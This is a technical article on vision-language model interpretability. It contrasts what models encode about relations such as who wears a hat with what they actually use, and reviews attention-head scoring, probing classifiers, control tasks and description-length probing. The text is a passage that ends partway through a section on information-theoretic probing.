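# Encoding versus use in multimodal models: what attention patterns, probes and behavioural tests show

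## What it means for a model to encode a relation and to use it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces an output such as an answer to a question about a photograph or a score for how well a caption fits it. Besides whether the answers are right, researchers often want to know whether a model has information about how the things in a picture relate to one another, and whether that information affects its answers.

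*Do Vision-and-Language Transformers Learn Grounded Predicate-Noun Dependencies?* (Nikolaus, Salin et al., 2022) tests models with examples such as a picture of a man in a hat beside a woman in glasses, paired with the captions "A man is wearing a hat" and "A man is wearing glasses". Both captions name only things that are in the picture, so a model that merely checks words against objects cannot tell which is correct. To pick the right one, it has to connect "man" with "hat".

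What would show that a model makes this connection? Three claims are easy to run together:

- Attention: a component inside the model links the right word to the right part of the image, as when "wearing" draws mostly on the man, a pattern that Li, Yatskar and colleagues (2020), in *What Does BERT with Vision Look At?*, found in an early VLM called VisualBERT.
- Recovery: a small classifier that sees only the model's internal numbers can work out who has the hat on. Researchers call such a classifier a probe.
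- Dependence: the model prefers the hat caption because of this information, and would give a different answer if the information were different.

A representation encodes a property if someone can recover the property from it, whether or not the model uses it. A model uses encoded information if changing that information, with everything else fixed, changes the model's prediction. Attention is harder to classify as encoding or use, and understanding why requires knowing what the components do.

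### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Nearly all current VLMs are transformers, networks that work on a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a starting vector for each. The designer must choose how to divide an image. An object detector can draw boxes around likely objects, with a vector for each boxed region, or a grid can divide the image into small squares, called patches, with a vector for each. An image of H × W pixels, cut into squares of side P, gives HW/P² patches. For example, a 224 × 224 image with 14-pixel patches gives 256.

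The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Both steps add their result to the vector that is already there:

x ← x + attention(x)

x ← x + feed-forward(x)

A hidden state is the vector at one position after one layer. Most models rescale these vectors as they pass through the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at a position the residual stream, and treats it as a channel through which layers pass information to one another. Different layers can write to different dimensions of the stream, and what one layer adds stays there unless another layer removes it. So a hidden state can easily carry information that no later layer uses.

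### What an attention head adds

The attention step consists of several heads that run in parallel. For a given position, say the word "wearing", a head compares that position's vector with the vector at every position it can draw on, and turns the comparisons into attention weights: positive numbers that add up to 1. Write α_j for the weight on position j and x_j for the vector there. The head then adds this to the hidden state at "wearing":

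W_O Σ_j α_j W_V x_j

The model learns the matrices W_V and W_O in training. The head multiplies each x_j by W_V, which picks out some of the information in it, sums the results weighted by α_j, and multiplies the sum by W_O, which determines where in the hidden state the result goes. The weight α_j determines only how much comes from position j. The two matrices determine what information comes from there and which dimensions it goes into, and Elhage and colleagues stress that this is completely separable from how much comes from each position. A heat map of attention weights shows only α.

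### The grammar of the example

A dependency relation is a labelled grammatical link between two words. In "A man is wearing a hat", "man" is the subject of "wearing" (labelled nsubj) and "hat" is its direct object (dobj). Both words are linked to the verb, not to each other. Entity grounding means linking "man" to the region of the image that shows the man. Syntactic grounding means linking a word to the region of its grammatical neighbour, as when "wearing" attends to the region showing the man.

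The two captions have the same grammar, with "glasses" in place of "hat", and the picture contains a region for every noun in both. An attention head could link "wearing" to its subject equally well in the true caption and the false one. To tell them apart, the model has to combine the grammatical links with the layout of the picture to determine whether the object in the caption is on the man or the woman.

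### Two designs

VisualBERT (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019) extends BERT, a text-only transformer. An object detector proposes regions, and the model builds a vector for each by adding the region's visual features to a marker that identifies the input as image rather than text (and a position vector, where a dataset supplies matches between words and regions). Word and region vectors then enter a single encoder with 12 layers, 12 heads in each layer, and hidden states of 768 numbers, so words and regions can attend to each other from the first layer on. The model was trained on about 100,000 captioned photographs to fill in missing words with the help of the image and to judge whether a caption belonged to it. The design is convenient for studying relations because a man in a photograph, for example, is one box or a few overlapping ones, which makes it easy to tell whether a head attends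 to him.

Most current models have a different design, which *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes as typical. A vision encoder turns the patches into feature vectors, a projector converts these to the format of a language model's token vectors, and the language model processes the resulting image tokens and the text tokens together through the same layers. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 splits an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, which it averages down to 256 image tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL compresses each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token and also injects features from several depths of the vision encoder into the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Some models have no vision encoder, only a step that turns each patch into a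 vector.

In this newer design the man is harder to locate. If a picture has 256 image tokens and he fills a quarter of it, about 64 tokens cover him. The vision encoder has also mixed information between patches before the language model receives it, so a token over his shoulder may already carry information about the hat. In many of these models a position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so when the image comes first, words can draw on image tokens but not the reverse. Some recent models also have few layers with ordinary attention weights to inspect. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) lists 18 of the 24 layers in Qwen3.5-2B as linear attention, which needs less computation, and six as full attention.

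### A relation that the output never reads

Suppose that a model has to answer "What is the man wearing?" with "hat" or "glasses", and that its final hidden state consists of just two numbers, (s, r). The number s comes from the text alone and reflects which answer is more common in the training captions. The number r comes from the picture: +1 if the man has the hat, −1 if he has the glasses. The output is

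P(hat) = σ(2s + 0·r)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Let s be 0.7 throughout.

| Picture | (s, r) | Probe's reading of r | P(hat) | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in hat | (0.7, +1) | hat | 0.80 | hat |
| Man in glasses | (0.7, −1) | glasses | 0.80 | hat |

The probe is right every time. But if an experimenter changes r to −1 in the first case, P(hat) stays at 0.80, because the output multiplies r by zero. The model encodes the relation perfectly but does not use it. On a test with equal numbers of both pictures, the probe scores 100% and the model 50%, so the problem is visible. But if 95% of the men in the test wear hats, the model also scores 95%, and a reader could easily think that it does well because it encodes the relation.

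Something close to this happens in real models. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) reports that the middle layers of three VLMs encode answers that the models do not give, and that replacing the hidden states at those layers does not make the models give them. The only causal effect it found came from a single head in one of the models, and the answers were not encoded there. The paper tested only standard replacement of whole hidden states and heads, so a finer method could still find a connection.

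### A head with its weight in the right place

Now take a head that, at the word "wearing", puts 0.9 of its attention on the man's region and 0.1 on the woman's. Let the man's region have the vector (3, 1) and the woman's (−3, −1), and let the two matrices together keep only the second number, so that (a, b) becomes (0, b). The head adds

0.9 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (0, −1) = (0, 0.8)

to the hidden state. Suppose that everything after this head reads only the first number. Then the head contributes nothing to the answer. Swap the weights, so that the woman gets 0.9, and the head adds (0, −0.8) instead; the answer is still the same. A heat map of this head would look like very good evidence that the model understands the caption. A probe would agree with it, since the sign of the second number shows which person the head attended to. The claims about attention and recovery are both true of this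 model, and the claim about dependence is false.

A head can also have little effect because the vector it passes on is nearly zero. If the vector from the man's region has length 0.01 after the two matrices and the vector from the woman's region has length 5, the man's region contributes 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the woman's contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The woman's region contributes more than fifty times as much, although its attention weight is only a ninth as large.

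Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found such cancellation in BERT. Earlier work had shown that many of BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator, a marker between stretches of text, and that changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of what the heads passed on. For the separator, weight and vector length were negatively correlated (rank correlation −0.69), so large weights tended to fall on small vectors and little information moved. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06), so the weight there is incomplete but not systematically misleading. Measuring lengths would not have exposed the head in the toy example, though, because its output, (0, 0.8), is long enough but lies in a direction that nothing later in the model uses.

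### Use as a counterfactual

Both examples tested use by changing one thing by hand, leaving the rest alone and checking whether the answer changed. This follows the interventionist account of causal explanation, in which explaining an outcome means finding what makes a difference to it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies this account to neural networks. Let h be a hidden state, h′ the same state with only its information about the relation changed, and F the rest of the model's computation. The model uses the relation on this input if F(h′) differs from F(h). One way to replace h is activation patching, which copies in the hidden state from a run on another picture, but that state may differ from h in other ways too.

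In the toy model, r has a slot to itself, so an edit can change only r. There is no reason to expect this in a real hidden state with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) considers how BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave", but the difference disappears when an experimenter removes the information about singular and plural from the hidden state. If the edit changed nothing else, this suggests that BERT was using number. If the edit also scrambled information about the structure of the sentence, that could explain the result instead. Harding therefore requires that probes for every other property give about the same reading after the edit as before, and concedes that real experiments will only approximate this.

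Harding's definition also differs from the one above in that it counts information as used only if removing it makes the model's performance worse. Suppose a model reads r backwards and answers "glasses" whenever the man has the hat. Removing r would improve the model's score, even though r drives its answers. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields think about representation, calls such cases misuse and compares them to a person in prism glasses who reaches to the wrong side of an object. A study of why models fail needs to count misuse as use, so a change in the prediction is the better criterion here.

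A model can use a relation to varying degrees. If we replace the 0 in the toy model's output with 0.2, flipping r moves P(hat) from 0.83 to 0.77, so the relation has some influence but the answer is still "hat". If we replace the 0 with 3, the same flip moves P(hat) from 0.99 to 0.17. Real models also use some properties more than others. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased grammatical properties from BERT's final hidden states and measured how well it still predicted words. Accuracy fell from 94% to 62% without coarse part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on). It did not fall at all without information about where phrases begin, although a probe could detect this with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer.

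Use is also relative to a task. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant to a rat until it needs somewhere to climb out. Likewise, the toy model might ignore r when asked what the man is wearing but rely on it when asked who has the hat. Harding makes the task part of the definition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about what a model represents much less general, and so less useful as explanations. The objection is fair against a theory of representation but has less force against a definition of use, because a prediction is always made on some task. Defining use relative to a task does, however, limit what a negative result can establish. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, tested ten VLMs and found that encoded spatial information affected the answer only from the middle layers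 onwards, with effects that varied by token position and prompt format. An experimenter who tested only one early layer and one prompt could have wrongly concluded that the models never use this information.

In real models, attention patterns and probes give evidence about what a model links or encodes. Tests with matched captions or images measure only the answers, and tests that remove or degrade the image show whether the answers depend on it at all. Disabling heads and editing hidden states intervene on the model itself, so they come closest to testing whether the model uses a relation.

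## Attention heads that link words to image regions

VisualBERT has 144 attention heads, so for almost any caption at least one heat map will show the verb attending to the right person. That can easily happen by chance. To show that a particular head regularly links verbs to their subjects, researchers have to score it over many captions. The scoring method comes from work on text-only models.

### Scoring a head as a classifier

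Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each head in BERT as a classifier that needs no training. For a given word, the head's prediction is whichever other word receives the most attention. Clark and colleagues applied this to Wall Street Journal sentences with dependency annotations, and counted how often the prediction was the word's grammatical neighbour. Write A_ij for the attention from word i to word j, and E for all the word pairs (i, j) that a given relation links in a given direction. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, define the score in this way:

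accuracy = (pairs in E for which A_ij is the largest weight from i) / (all pairs in E)

In one head, determiners such as "the" attend most to their noun 94.3% of the time, and in another, direct objects attend most to their verb 86.8% of the time.

Some relations, though, are easy to predict from English word order. An adjective usually stands just before its noun, so a head that always attends to the next word will look as if it tracks adjectives. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a fixed rule such as "the word two places to the left", using the best distance for each relation. For direct objects, the rule is right only 40.0% of the time, so the head is clearly doing more than attending to a fixed position. For adjectives, the best head is right 75.6% of the time and the rule 68.3%. For compounds such as "tennis racket", the figures are 70.4% and 70.2%, so the head is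 barely better than the rule.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, included this comparison in their definition of a syntactic head. They studied translation models with 48 encoder heads, and called a head syntactic only if its accuracy was at least 10% higher than that of a baseline that always picks the most frequent relative position. In an English-to-Russian model trained on film subtitles, the best head for linking verbs to their subjects had an accuracy of 77%, compared with 45% for the baseline. For adjectives, the best head scored 81% and the baseline 80%, so the head did not qualify.

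Clark and colleagues used such scores to study what information a model had learned. They counted a head that tracks a relation as an important finding even if the model does not always use that head to make predictions.

### From words to boxes

Li and colleagues applied the method to VisualBERT. They took the model after its training on COCO, the collection of captioned photographs, and trained it further on captioned photographs from Flickr30K, again by having it fill in missing words. They examined the heads without first fine-tuning the model for any task. They tested the heads on the validation set of Flickr30K Entities, which links phrases in the captions to boxes in the photographs. They ran a parser over the captions and treated its output as the correct grammar.

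Take the caption "A man is wearing a hat" and the photograph of a man in a hat beside a woman in glasses. Suppose that at the word "wearing" one head distributes its attention like this:

| Position | Attention from "wearing" |
|---|---|
| All the words together | 0.70 |
| Box around the man | 0.12 |
| Box around the woman | 0.08 |
| Box around the hat | 0.06 |
| All other boxes | 0.04 |

The scoring ignores the 0.70 that goes to words and takes the box with the most attention, here the man's. That box comes from the object detector and will rarely match the annotated one exactly, so the two only need an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. IoU is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the annotated box is 200 pixels wide and 400 high, and the detector's box is 180 by 400 and lies inside it, the IoU is 72,000/80,000 = 0.9.

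The head is therefore correct for the subject of "wearing". It is incorrect for the direct object, because the hat's box, which measures 80 by 60 pixels and lies inside the man's box, has an IoU with the man's box of only 4,800/72,000, or about 0.07. A head has only one top box per word, so it can hardly ever be correct for both relations, and a model that tracks both at the verb needs at least two heads. The caption also supplies two trials for determiners ("A" with the man's box and "a" with the hat's) but none for the link between "is" and "wearing", since neither word names something with a box.

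As a baseline, Li and colleagues used the box with the highest detector confidence. If that box contains the woman, the baseline matches every word in the caption to her.

In entity grounding, a word such as "man" should attend to the image region showing the man. The best head did this 50.77% of the time without training for the task, compared with 17.33% for the baseline. Accuracy was highest in the upper layers. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned VisualBERT to match phrases to boxes, and it then reached 70.40%. The detector's boxes limited any model to 86.97% on that data.

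For syntactic grounding, they reported the ten most common relations and counted only heads that, on average, send more than 20% of their attention from the relevant words to image regions. In the last column, 5-1 means head 1 in layer 5.

| Relation | Example of a link | Best head (%) | Baseline (%) | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| num | "two" → dogs | 67.44 | 23.15 | 9-11 |
| det | "a" → man | 54.01 | 19.59 | 10-1 |
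| amod | "white" → shirt | 45.96 | 18.67 | 10-9 |
| nn | "tennis" → racket | 34.06 | 16.33 | 10-9 |
| prep | "in" → man, in "a man in a hat" | 49.27 | 20.61 | 9-11 |
| punct | "." → man, in "A man in a hat." | 48.80 | 23.32 | 3-6 |
| nsubj | "wearing" → man, in "a man is wearing a hat" | 44.64 | 23.19 | 5-1 |
| partmod | "wearing" → man, in "a man wearing a hat" | 38.15 | 21.41 | 4-9 |
| pobj | "in" → hat | 32.82 | 17.34 | 11-11 |
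| dobj | "wearing" → hat | 30.24 | 9.82 | 11-11 |

Every relation has a head that beats the baseline by at least 15 points. But the best head for subjects is wrong more than half the time, and the best head for direct objects is wrong about 70% of the time.

### What else could produce these scores

In the first four rows, the attending words belong to the noun phrase that describes the region. When "a" attends to the man in "a man", this differs little from "man" attending to him, and the scores for determiners (54.01%) and entities (50.77%) are close. "White" also describes how the shirt looks, so a head could match the word to a white region without using grammar. The score for numbers may simply reflect that a phrase like "two dogs" can have several correct boxes. The evidence about relations between different things in the picture comes from subjects, objects, prepositions and participles,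 whose scores are mostly lower.

Li and colleagues also chose the best head and scored it on the same captions, so part of its score is luck. If all 144 heads had a true accuracy of 20%, the highest-scoring one would reach about 23% over 1,000 independent trials per head, and about 30% over 100. These are the ten most common relations in the data, so luck probably accounts for only a small part of gaps of 15 to 44 points. The bigger worry is that choosing the best of 144 heads will pick out one whose attention pattern happens to suit the data, such as a head that attends to people whenever the word is a verb.

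More recent work suggests that heads that perform well on one set of data also do so on new data, at least for finding objects. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that send a lot of attention to the image and concentrate it in one place. They chose three such heads per model from 1,000 training examples, without consulting the correct boxes, and then scored them on other parts of the data. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, a VLM of the newer design, the attention of three heads was enough to locate the object described by a phrase in 87.2% of cases on one standard test. Choosing the heads separately for each image lowered accuracy to 67.4%, because some heads concentrate on a region unrelated to the phrase.

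It is harder to rule out that the heads simply link verbs to people. Flickr30K images have only five or six annotated regions each, according to Cao, Gan and colleagues (2020) in *Behind the Scene*, and these include clothes and scenery. If a photograph shows only one person, that person is the only plausible subject of "wearing", so a head that links any verb to a person will be right. The baseline picks the most confident box whatever the caption says, with no preference for people, so a head can beat it without using grammar. Li and colleagues do not report separate scores for photographs of two or more people doing different things, which would be the obvious way to check this.

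One such case is a photograph of a woman whose husband is teasing her. In the lower layers, "woman" and "husband" both attend strongly to the woman, but by the final layers each attends to the right person. "Teased" attends to both people and "by" to the man. The example is a good one, but it comes from a figure that shows selected heads on captions where the attention matches the annotations.

Nearness could also explain the result, and the study lacks the control that Clark and Voita used. VisualBERT starts from the weights of BERT, which has some heads that put more than half of their attention on the previous word and others that do so on the next word. Such a head can copy information about "man" into the position of a neighbouring word. A head in a higher layer that does ordinary entity grounding will then attend to the man from that word too. A fair baseline would be the region of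 the nearest noun or, for subjects, the nearest noun to the left. Distinguishing this rule from grammar would require captions such as "The man beside the woman is wearing a hat", where the nearest noun to the left of the verb, "woman", is not its subject.

The punctuation result shows that this worry applies in practice. A full stop refers to nothing in a photograph, yet the best head for punctuation scores 48.80%, more than the best head for subjects. Li and colleagues do not explain this. A likely reason is that parsers attach the full stop to the main word of the caption. In "A man is wearing a hat." that word is the verb, which has no box, so the scoring skips it. In "A man in a hat." it is "man". The full stop therefore counts mainly in captions that are noun phrases, where the main noun tends to name the most prominent thing in the picture. A head that attends to whatever the caption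 is mainly about would then score highly on a relation that has no visual meaning. Consistent with this explanation, the baseline for punctuation is also the highest of the ten.

Kang and colleagues similarly read the attention of their localization heads from the last token of the phrase, a full stop in their example, because in a left-to-right model that token can carry information from the whole sentence. In VisualBERT, every position can draw on the whole caption, so a word's attention to a region may reflect the caption as a whole more than a dependency link between the word and the region's noun.

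None of this shows that the result for subjects is an artefact. The margin over the baseline is 21 points for subjects and 20 for direct objects, and a head that only attended to people would do badly on objects like hats. But it is unknown how much of those margins is due to grammar.

### Stronger controls in UNITER and LXMERT

Cao and colleagues used a better control on two other VLMs of the same period. UNITER, like VisualBERT, passes words and regions through a single encoder with 144 heads. LXMERT processes them separately at first, then lets them attend to each other in five further layers. They averaged each head's attention between annotated pairs of phrases and regions over the dataset and reported the highest average. They did the same with random links, pairing the region with a random phrase or the phrase with a random region. The random figure also comes from the best head, so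 choosing the best head raises both figures.

| Type of thing (UNITER) | Region to its phrase | Region to random phrase | Phrase to its region | Phrase to random region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.165 | 0.106 | 0.060 | 0.035 |
| Clothing | 0.157 | 0.092 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Animals | 0.285 | 0.139 | 0.137 | 0.047 |

Attention from regions to words clearly depends on the link. The weights are much smaller from words to regions, the direction that Li and colleagues measured in VisualBERT, and for clothing the link makes no difference. The two studies do not strictly conflict, because an image in these models usually has about 36 regions, so a region can receive the most attention with a weight of only 0.06. The models and their training also differ. Cao and colleagues found that the chosen head gave a linked pair more attention than all other pairs in 33% of cases for people, 37% for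 clothing and 53% for animals.

They also looked at attention between regions, which bears directly on who is wearing the hat. When one region is wearing another, the best head in UNITER puts an average weight of 0.311 on the link, against 0.049 for random pairs. But a hat nearly always overlaps with its wearer, and two random boxes often do not overlap, so a head that attends to overlapping boxes would produce much the same numbers. A further experiment suggests that the caption matters little here. A classifier given the attention weights of all 144 heads identified whether two regions were related with 69.81% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. With a caption from an unrelated image region, its accuracy was 64.66%, so about three quarters of the gain over chance remained.

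The same kind of classifier did little better than chance (50%) on links between words and regions. Given the attention weights of all 144 heads in UNITER for one phrase and one region, it correctly judged whether the phrase referred to the region 52.04% of the time. For LXMERT it reached 53.68%. A classifier on UNITER's hidden states reached at most 59.12%. These results seem at first to conflict with the finding that a single head in VisualBERT finds the right region half the time.

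The difference between the tasks explains at least part of it. Suppose that in one photograph the correct region gets a weight of 0.06 and the others 0.03, while in another the correct region gets 0.20 and the others 0.10. Choosing the region with the highest weight is correct in both. A classifier given one word-region pair at a time needs a fixed cut-off, and any cut-off low enough to accept the correct region at 0.06 will also accept the wrong regions at 0.10. Clark and colleagues trained a classifier that compares the candidate words within each sentence, using attention from all of BERT's heads. With attention alone, it correctly identified the word that a given word depends on in 61% of cases, and with word vectors added, in 77%. A model with word vectors and distances but no attention got 58%, and the classifier with both attention and word vectors got only 30% on a BERT with mostly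 random weights.

Cao and colleagues offer another explanation. They suggest that attention behaves differently for different types of thing, so no single weighting of the heads works for all of them. They also trained a classifier to name the type of a link (people, clothing and so on). It reached 75.10% for UNITER, where guessing gives 12.5%, but it also reached 58.0% for an untrained UNITER, so training the model accounts for only part of the margin over guessing. For LXMERT, the classifier did better on the untrained model (66.0%) than on the trained one (54.47%).

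Finally, Cao and colleagues asked whether UNITER attends more to text or to the image. They took the first token of the input, which such models usually use to make predictions, and added up its attention to all words and to all image regions. Words received more, especially in the middle layers. In an untrained UNITER, the image received 0.66 and the text 0.28, mainly because there are more regions than words, so training reversed the balance. Cao and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on text for its decisions. Attention weights alone are not enough evidence for this, because an earlier head may have copied information from the image into the position of a word, and attention to that word then brings in the image as well.

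Ilinykh and Dobnik (2022), in *Attention as Grounding*, measured the share of attention that goes to the right object in a model that writes descriptions of rooms. When the model processed a noun phrase, heads in the first layer put on average 16% of their attention to the image on the matching object, and heads in deeper layers put up to 29%. The best head reached 33%. These figures are rough because a program matched phrases to objects by similarity of meaning, and only 44.39% of its matches agreed with a person's matches for ten images. The pattern was much less clear for words like "on" and "next to", where attention to the objects involved was spread over many heads. Ilinykh and Dobnik point out that a word for a relation has no image region of its own, so the model has to combine several sources to interpret it.

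### A by-product or a step in the computation

Li and colleagues also give a reason, apart from the scores, to expect syntactic grounding. Suppose a caption mentions a man wearing a white shirt, and the picture shows him among other pedestrians. To link "man" to the right person, the model has to work out how "man", "wearing", "white" and "shirt" belong together. They argue that having "wearing" attend to the man helps with this, and they call syntactic grounding "a natural byproduct of cross-modal reasoning".

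The training task gives some support to this, because drawing on the man's region at the position of the missing verb helps to fill the gap in "A man is ___ a hat". The order of the layers also partly fits. The best heads for subjects and participles are in layers 5 and 4, early enough to help the upper layers, where entity grounding is most accurate. But the best head for direct objects is in layer 11, with only one layer after it.

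"By-product" could mean that the attention from "wearing" to the man is a step towards finding him, or that it is only a side effect. In the first case, blocking it should make the model link "man" to the wrong pedestrian more often, and in the second, blocking it should change nothing. Li and colleagues did not switch off any head, so their results are compatible with both.

Li and colleagues compared the full VisualBERT model with a variant in which the image joins the text only in one extra layer at the end, so that words and regions cannot interact throughout the network. After fine-tuning, the variant matched phrases to boxes about as well as the full model (70.33% against 70.40%), but it was worse at judging whether a caption is true of a pair of photographs (64.6% against 67.4%). Interaction between words and regions in many layers therefore seems to help with judging captions, even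 though a model can learn to find boxes without it. The comparison does not isolate the effect of any particular head, because the variant lacks all of the early interaction and could adapt to its absence during training.

Researchers have disabled individual heads in newer VLMs. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that setting the output of a few important heads to zero harms object localization far more than zeroing unimportant ones. In the example pictures of *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026), masking the heads that normally attend to the described object makes the model draw the bounding box in the wrong place. Both experiments are about finding objects, which is comparable to "man" attending to the man, and do not test whether a model needs the link from "wearing" to him.

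## Classifiers trained on internal representations

Attention weights do not reveal what a hidden state contains. To find that out, researchers train a probe on it.

### How to train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a VLM encodes who is wearing the hat. The researcher collects pictures that each show a man and a woman, one of them wearing a hat, and labels each picture with the wearer. The model processes every picture with the same caption, "A man and a woman", because a caption that mentioned the hat could reveal who is wearing it. The researcher saves the hidden state at the word "man" from one layer of the frozen model, fits a classifier to most of the saved vectors, and tests it on the rest.

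The simplest classifier is linear. For a hidden state h, it computes

p = softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A has one row for each possible answer, so Ah + b gives every answer a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only A and b. With two possible answers, the probe just draws a flat boundary through the space of hidden states and checks which side h is on. A small nonlinear probe, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), adds a hidden layer:

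p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

Here g replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe learn bent boundaries. The MLP is also much larger than a linear probe. To sort vectors of 1,024 numbers into 45 parts of speech, a linear probe needs about 46,000 adjustable numbers, and an MLP with 1,000 hidden units needs over a million.

A dependency tree does not fit this format, because it connects all the words in a sentence. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, therefore trained a probe on distances. In "A man is wearing a hat", "man" and "hat" are two links apart, by way of "wearing", and the two articles are four links apart. The probe learns a single matrix B and computes, for each pair of words,

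d(i, j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

Training adjusts B until these squared distances match the numbers of links as closely as possible. For a new sentence, joining the words that are closest together gives a tree. A second probe matches the squared length of Bh_i to the depth of word i, which is the number of links between it and the top of the tree.

The distance is squared because squared distances can match any tree exactly. Suppose each link has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and each word's position is reached from the top by taking a step of length 1 in the direction of each link along the way. The two articles then differ by one step in each of four directions, so by Pythagoras their squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, the number of links between them. Hewitt and Manning found a suitable B for BERT and for ELMo, an older text-only model, but not for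 their baselines.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe has its own parameters and training data, so it can do well on a task even if the model computes little of what the task requires. For example, "hat" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that can identify a word from its vector could memorise a part of speech for each word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorise. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps it the same in all sentences, so that "hat" might always count as a preposition. These tags have nothing to do with language, so a probe can learn them only word by word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For the first layer of ELMo, the results were:

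| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 97.2 − 80.6 = 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large MLP learns random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduces its accuracy and makes it much more selective. On the task of finding the word that each word depends on, the large MLP scores higher on the control version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

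Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer has higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second has higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of a word may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help with both the linguistic task and the control task.

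Accuracy on the control task depends on the model being probed as well as on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran the task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. An MLP probe learned the random tags with 69.58% accuracy on the trained model and 45.71% on the copy. If memorising depended only on the probe, the two figures would be about the same. A recent review of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents selectivity, which relies on this task, as the check on probe accuracy.

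The random copy is a useful baseline because it shows how accurate a probe can be without anything the model learned in training. On real parts of speech, the same kind of probe scored 94.01% on the trained GPT-2 and 47.89% on the random copy. Always guessing the most common tag gives 12.58%. So about half of the probe's accuracy depends on GPT-2's training.

### Counting the effort

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring this effort in bits. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them. If both had the same trained probe, sending a label to which the probe gives probability p would take only −log₂ p bits. But the receiver starts without a trained probe,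 so the method must also count the bits needed for the receiver to get one.

In one version, called online coding, the sender transmits the first t labels without help. Both people train a probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With K possible labels, the total is

L = t log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(y_i | h_i)

The sum covers all labels y_i after the first block, and each probability comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks.

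Suppose we have 1,000 pictures, each labelled "man" or "woman" for the wearer of the hat. The first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode. In one VLM, the information is so clear that a probe trained on those 100 pictures gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 from then on. The other 900 labels take 0.15 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. In a second VLM, the probe gives the right answer a probability of only 0.6 for the next 400 pictures and 0.9 for the last 500, so the total is about 100 + 295 + 76 = 471 bits. The second probe ends up as good as the first but needs many more examples.

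Voita and Titov found much larger differences in ELMo. A probe on its first layer scored 97.5% on parts of speech and 91.9% on the control task, but encoding the labels took 96 kilobits for parts of speech and 515 for the control task. Another version of the method, which also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave 85 and 470 kilobits. For ELMo's input layer, accuracy was higher on the control task (96.3%) than on the real one (93.7%), but the control task needed the longer code. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly for eight of the ten probe designs tested on that layer, and description length for none.

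They also replaced everything above ELMo's word vectors with random matrices. A probe still identified the dependency relation between two words with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 94.0% for the trained model and 80.9% for the word vectors alone. Most of the improvement over word vectors therefore comes from mixing in information about neighbouring words, which even random layers do. Description length separated the two models more clearly, at 74 kilobits for the trained model and 106 for the random one.

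*Pareto Probing* (2020) similarly argues that researchers should weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, since a method that ignores this trade-off is easy to game.

### Information that the input already contains

A photograph already determines who is wearing the hat. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make the same point about sentences and grammar, and draw a surprising conclusion from it. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, which is how much a representation R reduces uncertainty about a property T:

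I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

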